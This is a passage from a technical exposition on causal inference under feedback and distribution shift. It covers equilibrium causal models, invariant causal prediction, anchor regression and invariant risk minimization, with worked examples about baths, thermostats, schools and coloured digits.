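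The routes always disagree if the feedback passes through another variable in the model, provided that neither the settled model nor the model over time contains a causal loop at any single moment. Depth in the bath meets these conditions. It affects its own rate of change through pressure and outflow. Dash suspected that even with such loops, settling a variable with feedback always makes the routes disagree unless the variable is self-regulating, but he had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

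A model of the same bath can pass or fail the test depending on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out pressure and outflow, the model over time becomes $dD/dt = Q_{\text{in}} - KD$, in which depth is self-regulating. The settled model is $D = Q_{\text{in}}/K$, and holding the depth fixed no longer leads to a false prediction about pressure, because the model doesn't include pressure. Dash found this disturbing because people who build causal models are used to adding and removing detail freely.

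A further theorem shows that, under the conditions that guarantee disagreement, there is always some set of variables that, when fixed, stops the system from settling. Suppose someone wants a shallower bath and consults the settled model, in which a lower outflow means lower pressure and depth. They replace the drain with a pump that removes exactly 4 units a minute.

| Action on a settled bath with $K = 2$ | Prediction of the settled model | What happens |
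|---|---|---|
| Open the drain to $K = 3$ | Depth 2, outflow 6 | Depth 2, outflow 6 |
| Hold the depth at 5 | Pressure 3, outflow 6 | Pressure 5, outflow 10 |
| Pump out 4 a minute, whatever the pressure | Depth settles at 2 | Depth rises by 2 every minute |

The pump cuts the only connection between the depth and its rate of change, so the bath overflows. In Dash's version, a gas supports a weighted piston, and the equilibrium model implies that a greater force on the underside of the piston will lower it. But someone who directly applies a greater force pushes the piston out of the cylinder. Dash asks readers to imagine that the height of the piston is instead the level of cancer in a group of patients.

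Dash also simulated baths in which pressure and outflow take a little time to adjust. He recorded 10,000 of them at each of 29 times, ran a standard program for inferring causal structure on the records, and repeated this 50 times. In the earliest records the program found no causal relations. In later ones it found depth causing pressure, then pressure also causing outflow, and only after about a thousand steps did it find Simon's backward-looking order. Between 20 and 750 steps it never recovered any of the four expected structures. Data collected at intermediate times may therefore support no sensible causal model, and data collected late support one that misleads anyone who plans to hold the depth fixed.

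### Recording which equation an action replaces

One repair is to record which variable each equilibrium equation came from. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, derive structural equations from a system's behaviour over time and assign each equilibrium equation to the variable whose rate of change produced it. In the bath, the balance equation $Q_{\text{out}} = Q_{\text{in}}$ belongs to depth. Holding the depth at 5 therefore replaces that equation with $D = 5$ and keeps the others, which gives the right pressure and outflow.

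To get a structural equation for depth, though, one has to solve depth's equilibrium equation for $D$, and $Q_{\text{out}} = Q_{\text{in}}$ doesn't contain $D$. The derivation works only if the system comes to rest under every intervention one wants to represent, and the bath with the pump never does. When a system meets this condition, the method gives a clear meaning to structural equations that form a loop. If two adjoining rooms warm each other, the equation for each room gives the temperature at which it would settle if someone held the other room's temperature fixed.

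Systems that behave differently over time can have the same structural equations. A bath with ten times the floor area settles at the same depth but takes ten times as long. The equations therefore contain no information about how long to wait for a result.

*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) shows that some systems don't fit structural equations at all. As an invented example, suppose a pipe joins two equal tanks with water levels of 2 and 6. Water flows until the levels match, so the equilibrium equation for each tank is $L_1 = L_2$, which any pair of equal levels would satisfy. Both levels settle at 4, because the total was 8 at the start and no water escaped. If someone holds the first tank at 5 with a hose, the second also rises to 5 and the total becomes 10. The equation $L_1 + L_2 = 8$ is needed to predict the levels, but it belongs to neither tank and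 applies only while nobody holds either level.

Blom and colleagues propose *causal constraints models*, which list each equation together with the interventions under which it applies. This resembles Hurwicz's definition of structure as relative to a specified set of modifications. Blom and colleagues build the list from the differential equations and starting conditions, and apply the method to a common chemical reaction and the ideal gas law. The method is a sound way to organise what an analyst knows, but an analyst with only equilibrium data doesn't know the differential equations it requires.

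Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020) found that for some models a single diagram of the variables cannot unambiguously show both which variables are independent in the data and what interventions would do. They add the equations to the diagram, so the analyst has to state which equation an action changes.

### Intervening and letting go

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger thinks Dash judged equilibrium models too harshly. Weinberger's *Intervening and Letting Go* returns to the example of the gas under a piston. The gas's pressure times its volume is proportional to its temperature. Suppose the pressure is 4 and the volume is 3, and the temperature then doubles, so that their product rises from 12 to 24. If a pin holds the piston, the volume stays at 3 and the pressure rises to 8. If the piston is free and carries a fixed weight, the pressure returns to 4 and the volume settles at 6. So pressure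 is an effect when the piston is pinned and a cause when it is free, and Simon's method gives the right causal order for each set-up.

Dash objects that the free-piston model becomes wrong when someone inserts a pin. The pinned-piston model also becomes wrong when someone removes the pin, but critics don't count that against it, because the usual notation has a symbol for fixing a variable and none for releasing it. Weinberger argues that this is an arbitrary reason to prefer one model. Each model is right as long as nobody changes whether the piston can move.

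He also distinguishes holding a variable fixed from giving it a single push. If someone raises the bath to a depth of 5 by pouring in one jug of water, the extra water drains away and the depth returns to 3, as the settled model implies. The equilibrium changes only if someone keeps the depth at 5.

This defence works for some uses of the settled bath model. Someone who wants a depth of 4 can get it by setting the drain to $K = 1.5$, as the model predicts. The defence is less convincing for the claim that pressure causes depth. If suction at the drain held the pressure there at 5, outflow would be 10 and the bath would empty, whereas the model predicts a depth of 5. Weinberger admits a similar difficulty with the gas. Adding weight to a free piston raises the pressure by first compressing the gas, so this is not obviously an intervention on pressure. He answers that the weight alone fixes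 the resting pressure, while the resting volume depends on both weight and temperature. Temperature must therefore alter how volume responds to pressure, which he takes as evidence that pressure is the cause. This gives the arrow from pressure to volume a meaning without showing how an engineer could use it.

Weinberger accepts that an equilibrium model does not show which variables we should avoid intervening on. A model of how the system changes over time can show this, and both gas models follow from it.

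### A thermostat that hides the heating

Feedback can also make a working lever look useless. Let $O$ be the outdoor temperature, $H$ the number of degrees that the heating adds, and $e$ small influences such as sunshine that the thermostat doesn't correct for. The room's temperature is

$$R = O + H + e.$$

A thermostat with a target of 20 sets $H = 20 - O$, so $R = 20 + e$. If $e$ is unrelated to the weather, heating and room temperature are uncorrelated. Yet if someone switches the heating to manual and adds a degree, the room gets a degree warmer. The data are even more misleading if the thermostat makes up only 80% of the difference between 20 and $O$. Rooms are then colder on the days when heating is highest, and the regression slope of room temperature on heating is $-0.25$.

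Comparing towns doesn't reveal the effect of heating if they all have perfect thermostats. Regressing room temperature on heating gives a slope of zero in every town, however cold or variable the weather, and an analyst could mistake this stable result for proof that heating does nothing. Adding outdoor temperature to the regression doesn't help either, because under perfect control it carries the same information as the heating. A faulty boiler would help, because if its faults sometimes make the heating run a degree too high or too low, then among days with the same weather an extra degree of heating goes with an extra degree in the room.

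Weinberger notes that turning on an oven in the same room may raise the temperature five minutes later but not an hour later, because the thermostat cuts the heating to compensate. He suggests that such cases may violate *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables linked by a chain of causes are also statistically dependent. Many programs that infer causes from data rely on this assumption. While the thermostat is working, adjusting its setting changes the temperature an hour later, but turning on the oven does not.

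Biologists call this recovery *perfect adaptation*. A variable responds at first to a lasting change, then returns to its old value, as the outflow did after someone opened the drain. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, give conditions for recognising it from a system's differential equations, and others for detecting it in experimental data taken at equilibrium. They applied their method to a protein signalling model and tested the predictions on simulated and real measurements. They also show that perfect adaptation can lead causal discovery programs to draw arrows in misleading directions. Such feedback also limits invariant causal prediction.

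### What to find out about a settled system

Before relying on a relation found at equilibrium, an analyst needs to know what brought the system to rest and whether the planned action would interfere with it. The bath settled because its depth changed until the inflow and outflow matched. Adjusting the tap or the drain leaves this mechanism intact, but using a pump whose flow doesn't depend on the pressure does not. If nobody knows the mechanism, a small trial can show whether the system settles again. The trial has to last long enough, and it should change the system in the same way as the full action, since adding one jug of water, for example, wouldn't show the effect of holding the depth fixed.

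Whether an intervention works also depends on when the result is wanted. Opening the drain increases the outflow only temporarily. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, points out that which variables count as given from outside can also depend on the time scale. A researcher who measures many people once may still be able to study long-term effects. According to *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), Ryan and Dablander developed equilibrium causal models for this purpose, with explicit conditions for estimating them.

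Repeated measurements are better if they are available. *Learning Causal Models That Make Correct Manipulation Predictions With Time Series Data* (Voortman, Dash and Druzdzel, 2010) proposes learning causal models from them, so that the model includes how the system changes before it settles. But the measurements have to be frequent enough. Someone who checks the bath once an hour will miss the rise in outflow when the drain opens. Dash noted that no measurement is truly instantaneous, so the fastest mechanisms will usually have settled already.

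## How can invariance be tested in data?

Analysts who cannot experiment on a system often have data about it from several environments, such as different schools, years or countries. Peters and colleagues use such data to look for a target's direct causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, relies on the fact that the direct causes predict the target in the same way in every environment, as long as nothing acts on the target itself. The analyst doesn't need to know what made the environments differ, and proceeds as follows:

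1. List every possible set of candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the distribution of the target given those variables is the same in all environments, and discard the set if the test rejects this.
3. Report the variables that belong to every remaining set.

If no set remains, or the remaining sets have no variable in common, the analyst reports nothing.

In the school example, the target is understanding, and the candidates are teaching hours $H$ and the test score $T$. The table compares the original conditions with each of two reforms, one that let schools set their own timetables and one that made the exam noisier. It assumes plenty of data.

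| Variables in the set | Only the variance of hours changes | Only the noise in the exam changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails: variance of understanding goes from 2 to 5 | Passes: understanding looks the same |
| $H$ | Passes: slope stays at 1 | Passes: slope stays at 1 |
| $T$ | Fails: slope goes from 2/3 to 5/6 | Fails: slope goes from 2/3 to 1/3 |
| $H$ and $T$ | Passes: weights stay at 1/2 and 1/2 | Fails: weights go to 0.8 and 0.2 |
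| **The analyst reports** | $H$ | nothing |

After the timetable reform, two sets pass and both contain hours, so the analyst correctly reports hours. After the exam reform, the empty set passes, so no variable belongs to every passing set. The noisier exam shows that the test score is unreliable but provides no evidence about hours.

The method also gives a confidence interval for each variable's effect, which covers the intervals from every set that passes. After the timetable reform, hours have a weight of 1 in one set and 1/2 in the other, so the analyst knows that hours matter but not how much. With data from all three conditions, only the set with hours alone passes, and the interval narrows around 1.

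### The guarantee and its proof

Let $S^*$ be the set of true direct causes, and let $\alpha$, say 5%, be the test's highest probability of rejecting an invariant set. Then, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every variable the analyst reports is in $S^*$.

The proof is short. $S^*$ is on the list of sets and is invariant, so it passes with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Whenever it passes, any variable that belongs to every remaining set must also belong to $S^*$:

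$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ passes}} S \subseteq S^*.$$

The error guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$, so the analyst can test thousands of sets without correcting for their number. Accepting some other set by mistake can only shrink the list of reported variables.

The guarantee covers false reports but not missed causes, so a method that never reported any causes would also satisfy it. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear system with normally distributed noise, unlimited data will reveal every direct cause if each candidate variable has an environment in which someone sets only that variable to a value other than its average. This condition is demanding, but a single well-chosen intervention is sometimes enough.

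The most important assumption is that no environment acts on the target or changes its mechanism. Suppose new textbooks in one environment raise every pupil's understanding by 1 point, and nothing else changes. None of the four sets is then invariant, so with enough data they all fail the test and the analyst reports nothing. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, expect the method to show this caution when someone has intervened on the target.

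With less data the outcome can be worse. If the analyst predicts understanding from hours alone, the textbooks shift the average error by one standard deviation. The shift is about 0.7 standard deviations with no predictors or with both, but only 0.4 with the test score alone, because pupils with better textbooks also score higher. In roughly a third of samples with 40 pupils in each environment, the test score will be the only set of predictors to pass a 5% test on the average error, and the analyst will report that test scores cause understanding.

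The test has two further conditions. The analyst must not sort the data into environments by the target or anything the target affects, for instance by grouping together the pupils who ended up with the best understanding. The target also must not influence its own causes, as it would if schools added hours whenever pupils fell behind.

Control of the outcome can make the method uninformative even when its assumptions hold. In the towns with perfect thermostats, room temperature has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test and the analyst reports no causes.

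### Two ways to test a set

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for the second step. The first builds on Chow's test for a difference between regressions. The analyst fits a regression to all environments but one, predicts the target in the one left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would produce. The analyst repeats this for each environment, using a stricter threshold when there are more environments. The test is exact if the noise is normally distributed, but it is slow on large datasets.

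The second test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. It runs faster and is easier to adapt to yes-or-no outcomes, but it is only approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

Checking the variance of the errors matters because a slope can stay the same by coincidence. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, describe a variable that is caused by the target and has the same slope in two environments. The same coincidence can occur in the school example. Suppose a new exam awards only half a point for each unit of understanding, with as much luck as before. The slope of understanding on the score is still $1/(0.5 + 1) = 2/3$. But the variance of the errors doubles from 2/3 to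 4/3, so a test that compares variances can detect the change.

### Why passing is weak evidence

A set can pass either because the relationship is invariant or because the environments differ too little for the test to detect a change. Suppose the timetable reform raises the variance of hours only from 1 to 1.1, so the variance of understanding rises from 2 to 2.1. With 100 normally distributed pupils in each environment, a 5% test for equal variances will reject the empty set about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. Detecting the change four times out of five would take about 13,000 pupils in each environment. If the variance of hours rose to 4 instead, about 40 pupils in each would be enough.

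In the extreme case where two environments are identical, every set in the school example is invariant, including the test score alone, and the analyst should report nothing.

As long as the assumptions hold, low power only means that fewer variables are reported. Low power becomes dangerous when someone treats passing the test as proof that a set is invariant. For example, a minister with data from two nearly identical environments might find that the slope of 2/3 on the test score passes, and then rely on it when the exam next changes. The tests for structural breaks in economics had the same weakness.

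Stating how large a change the data can rule out is more informative. With 100 pupils in each of two similar environments, the difference between the estimated slopes on the test score has a margin of error of about 0.13. Two estimates of exactly 2/3 are therefore compatible with a true slope of 0.67 in one environment and nearly 0.8 in the other. Even a narrow margin applies only to the kinds of change that happened between those environments.

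Analysts can increase the test's power by collecting more data or by finding environments that differ more. Merging environments gives larger samples but averages away some of the differences between environments that the test relies on.

### Simulated systems, yeast and college degrees

Peters and colleagues compared their method, invariant causal prediction, with several others on 100 kinds of simulated linear system, using 1,000 datasets for each. Their method reported a false cause in no more than about 5% of datasets, consistent with its theoretical guarantee. Every other method had an error rate of 40% or more in some systems. But invariant causal prediction was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, while a method that relies on non-normal noise was the best in 54.

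They then used data on the activity of 6,170 genes in yeast. One environment was 160 samples of unmodified yeast, and the other came from 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To predict whether one gene affected another, they set aside the strain without the first gene and used other strains. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting the first gene pushed the activity of the second into the highest or lowest 1% of its normal range. About 9.2% of random guesses would be correct by this standard.

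Peters and colleagues could check eight of the method's predictions, and six were correct. The other methods got at most two right among their top eight. But the results depended on the settings. For each target, Peters and colleagues first picked out a few promising genes using either boosting or the lasso, both standard techniques. They also skipped any target that no set of genes fitted well, and they tried a strict and a loose version of that screen.

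| Test and technique for choosing candidates | Correct with the strict screen | Correct with the loose screen |
|---|---|---|
| Residual test, boosting | 6 of 8 | 9 of 21 |
| Residual test, lasso | 5 of 8 | 8 of 17 |
| Regression test, boosting | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| Regression test, lasso | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |

All of these are well above chance, though the numbers are small. At the threshold used, the guarantee should have kept the probability of even one false report below about 1%, but two of the main version's eight reports were false. Peters and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including hidden variables, curved relationships, deletions that changed other parts of the network, and correct predictions that counted as wrong under their standard.

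In a third application, Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 American high-school pupils to study what leads people to complete a college degree. The data did not come from an experiment, so they split the pupils into two environments by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two effects had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero: a high score on an achievement test made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely.

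The division assumes that distance has no direct influence on who gets a degree, which is doubtful because people who can study while living at home pay less. If it does have a direct influence, none of the sets that leave distance out is exactly invariant, and many of them passed only because the invariance test lacked power. The achievement test could then look like a cause for the same reason as the test score in the textbook example. Even if the result is right about who completes a degree, coaching pupils for the achievement test might not help them complete one.

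### Curved relationships

Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, show that the guarantee can fail if the analyst assumes straight lines and the true relationship is curved. In one of their examples, $X$ causes $Y$, and both affect a later variable $Z$:

$$Y = X + \tfrac{1}{2}X^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad Z = X^2 + \varepsilon + \eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent normal noise with equal variances. (The equation for $Z$ is what remains after substituting for $Y$.) Subtracting half of $Z$ from $Y$ removes the curve and leaves

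$$Y = X + \tfrac{1}{2}Z + \tfrac{1}{2}(\varepsilon - \eta).$$

The remaining noise is unrelated to $X$ and $Z$, so this linear equation holds however the distribution of $X$ changes. The slope of a linear regression on $X$ alone does change, because it depends on which part of the curve the data cover. The analyst would therefore report $Z$ as a cause of $Y$, although $Z$ is an effect of $Y$. Heinze-Deml and colleagues had to choose the numbers carefully to get this result.

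Testing is harder when the relationship may be curved, because no useful test can keep its false-alarm rate at the stated level without some assumption about the curve's shape. In simulations, Heinze-Deml and colleagues found that one fairly reliable approach was to fit a flexible curve to all the data and compare the errors across environments. But the methods they tested were poor at detecting the causes when there were more than two.

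They also studied fertility rates around the world, treating continents as environments. For this they used a different test, which uses the chosen variables to estimate a level that fertility should exceed a given share of the time, then checks whether that share is the same on every continent. Three sets of variables passed. One contained only the death rate of children under five, and the other two contained the infant death rate along with various economic measures. No variable belongs to all three sets, so the original method identifies no causes. But each set contains at least one of the two death rates, so if the true set of causes passed, at least one of the death rates is a cause. The two rates are too closely correlated to tell from the data which is a cause. All three models predict that fertility falls if both death rates fall.

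Heinze-Deml and colleagues also predicted how fertility would change in each continent using data from the other five. Their prediction intervals were meant to contain the true change at least 80% of the time and did so 88% of the time, compared with 61% for a standard machine-learning method that used all the variables. This result supports the intervals but doesn't directly test whether child mortality causes high fertility. That conclusion assumes that continents affect fertility only through the nine variables in the data, which Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge is debatable.

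### Data without labelled environments

Pfister and colleagues extend the method to data recorded over time, where nobody has divided the data into environments. They look for sets of variables whose relationship with the target stays the same over time. For each set, the analyst fits one regression and checks whether its errors change between blocks of time or drift gradually. The method can also account for past values of all the variables.

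They used monthly data from 1999 to 2017 to ask what influenced the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc within the same month. Six of the nine candidate causes concerned the policies of the Swiss National Bank, and the others described the economies of Switzerland and the euro area. The average change in the exchange rate and the regression coefficients were fairly stable, so tests of those alone could not reject the empty set. Only the variance of the errors changed enough to be useful. When they included four months of past values, three of their five tests identified the bank's foreign currency investments and Swiss GDP as causes, while the other two lacked power.

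Pfister and colleagues find these results economically plausible and present them as an illustration, but there are good reasons to doubt them. The Swiss GDP figures were converted to euros at the month's average exchange rate, so a change in the exchange rate would also change them. The bank could also buy foreign currency when the franc rose, which would be feedback from the target. From September 2011 to January 2015, it refused to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, which looks very much like an intervention on the target.

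### Hidden causes

A hidden cause of the target does no harm if it is unrelated to the measured causes and has the same distribution in every environment. It causes more trouble if it also affects a measured cause. Suppose the environments differ in school funding, which pays for teaching hours. Ambitious parents obtain more hours for their children and also help them at home, but ambition is not measured. Among pupils with the same hours, those at poorly funded schools tend to have more ambitious parents, so hours alone fails the invariance test. Funding alone passes, and so do funding and hours together, so the analyst reports funding.

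Funding is an indirect cause of understanding, not a direct one. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, any variable the analyst reports is at least an indirect cause, provided that no effects happen to cancel out. The official could safely act on funding, even though the method failed to report hours.

They also describe a weaker test that allows for hidden causes of this kind. It checks only whether some single set of coefficients leaves errors with the same distribution in every environment, even if those errors are related to the predictors. But ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients, so the analyst may have to search through many possible values.

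### The number of sets

The number of sets doubles with each new candidate, from 8,192 for 13 variables to more than a billion for 30. An analyst can shorten the search by stopping as soon as the empty set passes, or as soon as the sets that have passed share no variable. The analyst can also assume that there are only a few direct causes, or choose promising candidates first, as in the yeast study. Choosing candidates first weakens the guarantee, because it may leave out a true cause.

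Gu and colleagues proved that it is *NP-hard* to decide whether any set of variables gives the same nonzero linear prediction in two environments, even with unlimited data from both. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists, so there is probably no shortcut that always works. The problem remains hard even when the data are enough to determine the answer.

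More data therefore cannot remove the difficulty. In ordinary regression with many variables, fast methods may choose the wrong variables but still predict reasonably well. Gu and colleagues show that this isn't generally possible when the aim is an invariant prediction. Their result concerns the hardest cases, however, and real systems may be easier. Gu and colleagues also propose a regression that penalizes variables more heavily when including them makes predictions differ more between environments. Under extra conditions, it finds the direct causes while examining only small sets of variables.

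### Machines with known causes

In most of these applications nobody knows the true causes, so it is hard to tell whether a method worked. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled machines to provide real data with known causes. One is a wind tunnel with fans and barometers, and the other is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and several light sensors. They worked out the causal relations from physics and confirmed them with randomised experiments.

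One of their studies tests the assumption behind invariant causal prediction. They predicted the reading of a light sensor from different sets of variables, then changed the light source, the filters and the settings of other sensors. The regression that used only the three colour settings, which directly cause the reading, had the most stable errors. Adding other variables improved predictions under the original conditions but made them worse when an intervention affected those variables. The study shows that invariance holds in the machine, but because the researchers already knew the causes, it doesn't show that a search for invariant sets would have found them.

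Finding causes was harder. Two methods for recovering the whole causal diagram found the strong, linear effects of the light source but had trouble with the curved effects of the filters and with some weaker lamps. In the wind tunnel, a method for data recorded over time did about as well as random guessing, although the data suited it. Gamella and colleagues point out that failure on such simple machines is a reason to doubt a method, although success on them would not guarantee success elsewhere.

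The wind tunnel can also run its fans automatically to keep the pressure constant, so the fans and the pressure affect each other. If pressure is the target, the guarantee excludes this kind of feedback, so researchers could use the tunnel to measure how badly invariant causal prediction goes wrong under such feedback.

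## Do invariant predictors do better under new conditions?

People who only want to predict a target also have a reason to look for its direct causes. A predictor built on the direct causes should keep working in places and periods where other predictors fail. More precisely, it has the smallest worst-case error over all interventions that do not change the target's own mechanism.

The school example shows why. Let the predictor of understanding be $aH + cT$, where $H$ is teaching hours and $T$ is the test score. If someone fixes hours at $h$ and scores at $t$, understanding is $h + e$, and the mean squared error is

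$$\big((1-a)h - ct\big)^2 + 1.$$

Only $a = 1$ and $c = 0$ keeps this bounded, with an error of 1 whatever anyone does to hours or scores.

The causal predictor has a larger error under the original conditions: 1, compared with 1/2 for weights of 1/2 and 1/2. If coaching then adds $k$ points to every score, the error of the equal weights rises to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}k^2$. This stays below the causal predictor's error as long as $k$ is less than about 1.4, so an inspector who expects only a little coaching should keep using the test score.

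### Preparing for shifts of a limited size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method that lets the analyst choose how large a change to prepare for. It needs an *anchor*, a variable such as region or year that influences the system without being influenced by it. The method splits the prediction error $r = Y - X^\top b$ into the part that the anchor predicts, $P_A r$, and the rest, and then weights the first part by a number $\gamma$:

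$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b\; E\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,E\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. A larger $\gamma$ penalises predictors whose average error differs between regions or years. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the estimate approaches the one from instrumental variables, which uses only the variation that comes from the anchor.

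Their worked example fits the schools where funding pays for hours and ambitious parents both obtain more hours and help at home. Let $F$ be funding, equal to $1$ or $-1$, and let $G$ be the parents' ambition, which nobody measures:

$$H = F + G + \text{noise}, \qquad U = H + 2G + \text{noise},$$

where $G$ and both noise terms have variance 1. An hour of teaching adds 1 point of understanding. Ordinary regression gives 1.67, because pupils with more hours also tend to have more ambitious parents. Instrumental variables gives the correct 1. The table shows how well each coefficient predicts understanding in a new district where all schools have the same funding, which moves hours away from the old average by the amount shown.

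| Method | Coefficient | Error, no shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ (ignores differences due to funding) | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 |
| $\gamma = 1$ (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| $\gamma \to \infty$ (instrumental variables) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The true causal coefficient has the most stable error, but it predicts best only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that minimising their objective is the same as minimising the worst-case error over a set of shifts. These shifts go in directions in which the anchor already moved the system, and are at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as the anchor's typical effect. Here $\gamma = 5$ protects against shifts in hours of up to 2.24.

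Under other kinds of change, the causal coefficient can be a poor choice no matter how large the change is. If the parents in a new district are 2 units more ambitious and hours are otherwise at their old average, the causal coefficient has an error of 21 and ordinary regression has an error of about 10. Ordinary regression does better because extra hours are partly a sign of ambition, and its larger coefficient reflects that.

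Anchor regression may also fail to recover the causal coefficients. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the anchor is an environment indicator and the method does not recover them even as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. With such an anchor, the penalty depends only on differences in average error between environments. The timetable reform changed the variance of hours but no averages, so anchor regression would give the same result as ordinary regression for every value of $\gamma$.

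### One classifier for every environment

Both invariant causal prediction and anchor regression start from meaningful variables, like teaching hours, but a photograph consists of pixels, and no single pixel is a plausible cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so the program learns to recognise grass and fails when a cow stands on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, that difference is a clue that the program should ignore the grass.

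Their method, *invariant risk minimization*, looks for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Because this is hard to compute exactly, they add a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

$\Phi$ is the predictor, $R^e$ is its average error in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures how fast the error in each environment would change if all predictions were multiplied by a number $w$ slightly different from 1. It is zero if no small rescaling would reduce the error in any environment. In the school example, if we predict understanding as 2/3 of the test score, the penalty is zero under the original conditions but positive after the timetable reform, when the best weight is 5/6.

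Invariant risk minimization and invariant causal prediction can each succeed where the other fails. When the exam becomes noisier, only invariant risk minimization selects hours alone. After the timetable reform, only invariant causal prediction does, because weights of 1/2 and 1/2 have no penalty in either environment and a lower error than hours alone. Invariant risk minimization therefore selects those weights, and its predictions go wrong when coaching starts.

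Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then reversed a random 25% of the labels, so a program that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. *Plain training* means minimising the average error on all the training data together.

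| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on uncoloured images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The new method nearly matched a program that was given no colour information. But the test suited the method well, because it had one simple misleading cue, which reversed completely.

### How many environments, and which penalty?

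Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that linear predictors that are invariant across the training environments stay invariant in other environments, provided the training environments are numerous and different enough. With $d$ inputs and a representation that keeps $r$ independent features, the proof requires more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments, which is at least 20 for 10 inputs and one feature. They call the result pessimistic because two or three environments were enough in their experiments.

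In 2021 Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed that, in a linear model, the method can fail whenever there are no more environments than misleading features. Suppose cow photographs in one country score 2 points higher than camel photographs on greenness and 1 point higher on brightness, while in another country they score 1 point higher on greenness and 2 points higher on brightness. Neither cue is stable, but their sum is 3 points higher for cows in both countries. A classifier that uses the sum passes the test and then fails in a country where farmers keep cows in dark sheds. A third country with a different pattern could expose the problem, but photographs contain far more than two cues, so many more countries may be needed.

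In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) criticise the practical penalty because it can accept predictors that the original definition rules out. The penalty checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would improve them, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in that check.

The problem appears in a slightly changed version of the digits test, where 10% of the labels are reversed instead of 25%, the classes are $+1$ and $-1$, the error is squared error, and the program reads every shape and colour correctly. One predictor takes its sign from the shape, with a value of $\pm 0.956$ when the colour agrees with the shape and $\pm 0.294$ when it does not. Its penalty is zero in both training environments (apart from rounding), and its average error there is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best predictor that ignores colour. The method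 therefore ranks it above the predictor that ignores colour, however large $\lambda$ is. In the test environment, its error rises to 0.76, while the error of the predictor that ignores colour stays at 0.36.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the benefit. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports running the original code for invariant risk minimization on a different set of coloured digits, where it did no better than plain training. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses another version of the coloured digits. With 500 training images, invariant risk minimization reached 72% accuracy and plain training 69%. With 2,000 images, they reached 91% and 90%.

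In the influential *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed the method, used seven collections of images to compare plain training with methods designed for new conditions. When they implemented plain training carefully, it matched the best reported results. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings such as $\lambda$. Choosing these settings is difficult because the images that would show which setting works best come from an environment nobody has seen yet. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent testing.

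### Causal features against all features

These comparisons tested particular algorithms. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked the more basic question of whether causal features predict better in new conditions, regardless of the algorithm. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several populations. For each task, they used published research to select features that almost certainly affect the target and are almost certainly not affected by it. They also selected a broader set of "arguably causal" features.

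In the diabetes task, where the populations differed by race, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change how they eat. High blood pressure and heart disease were effects of diabetes.

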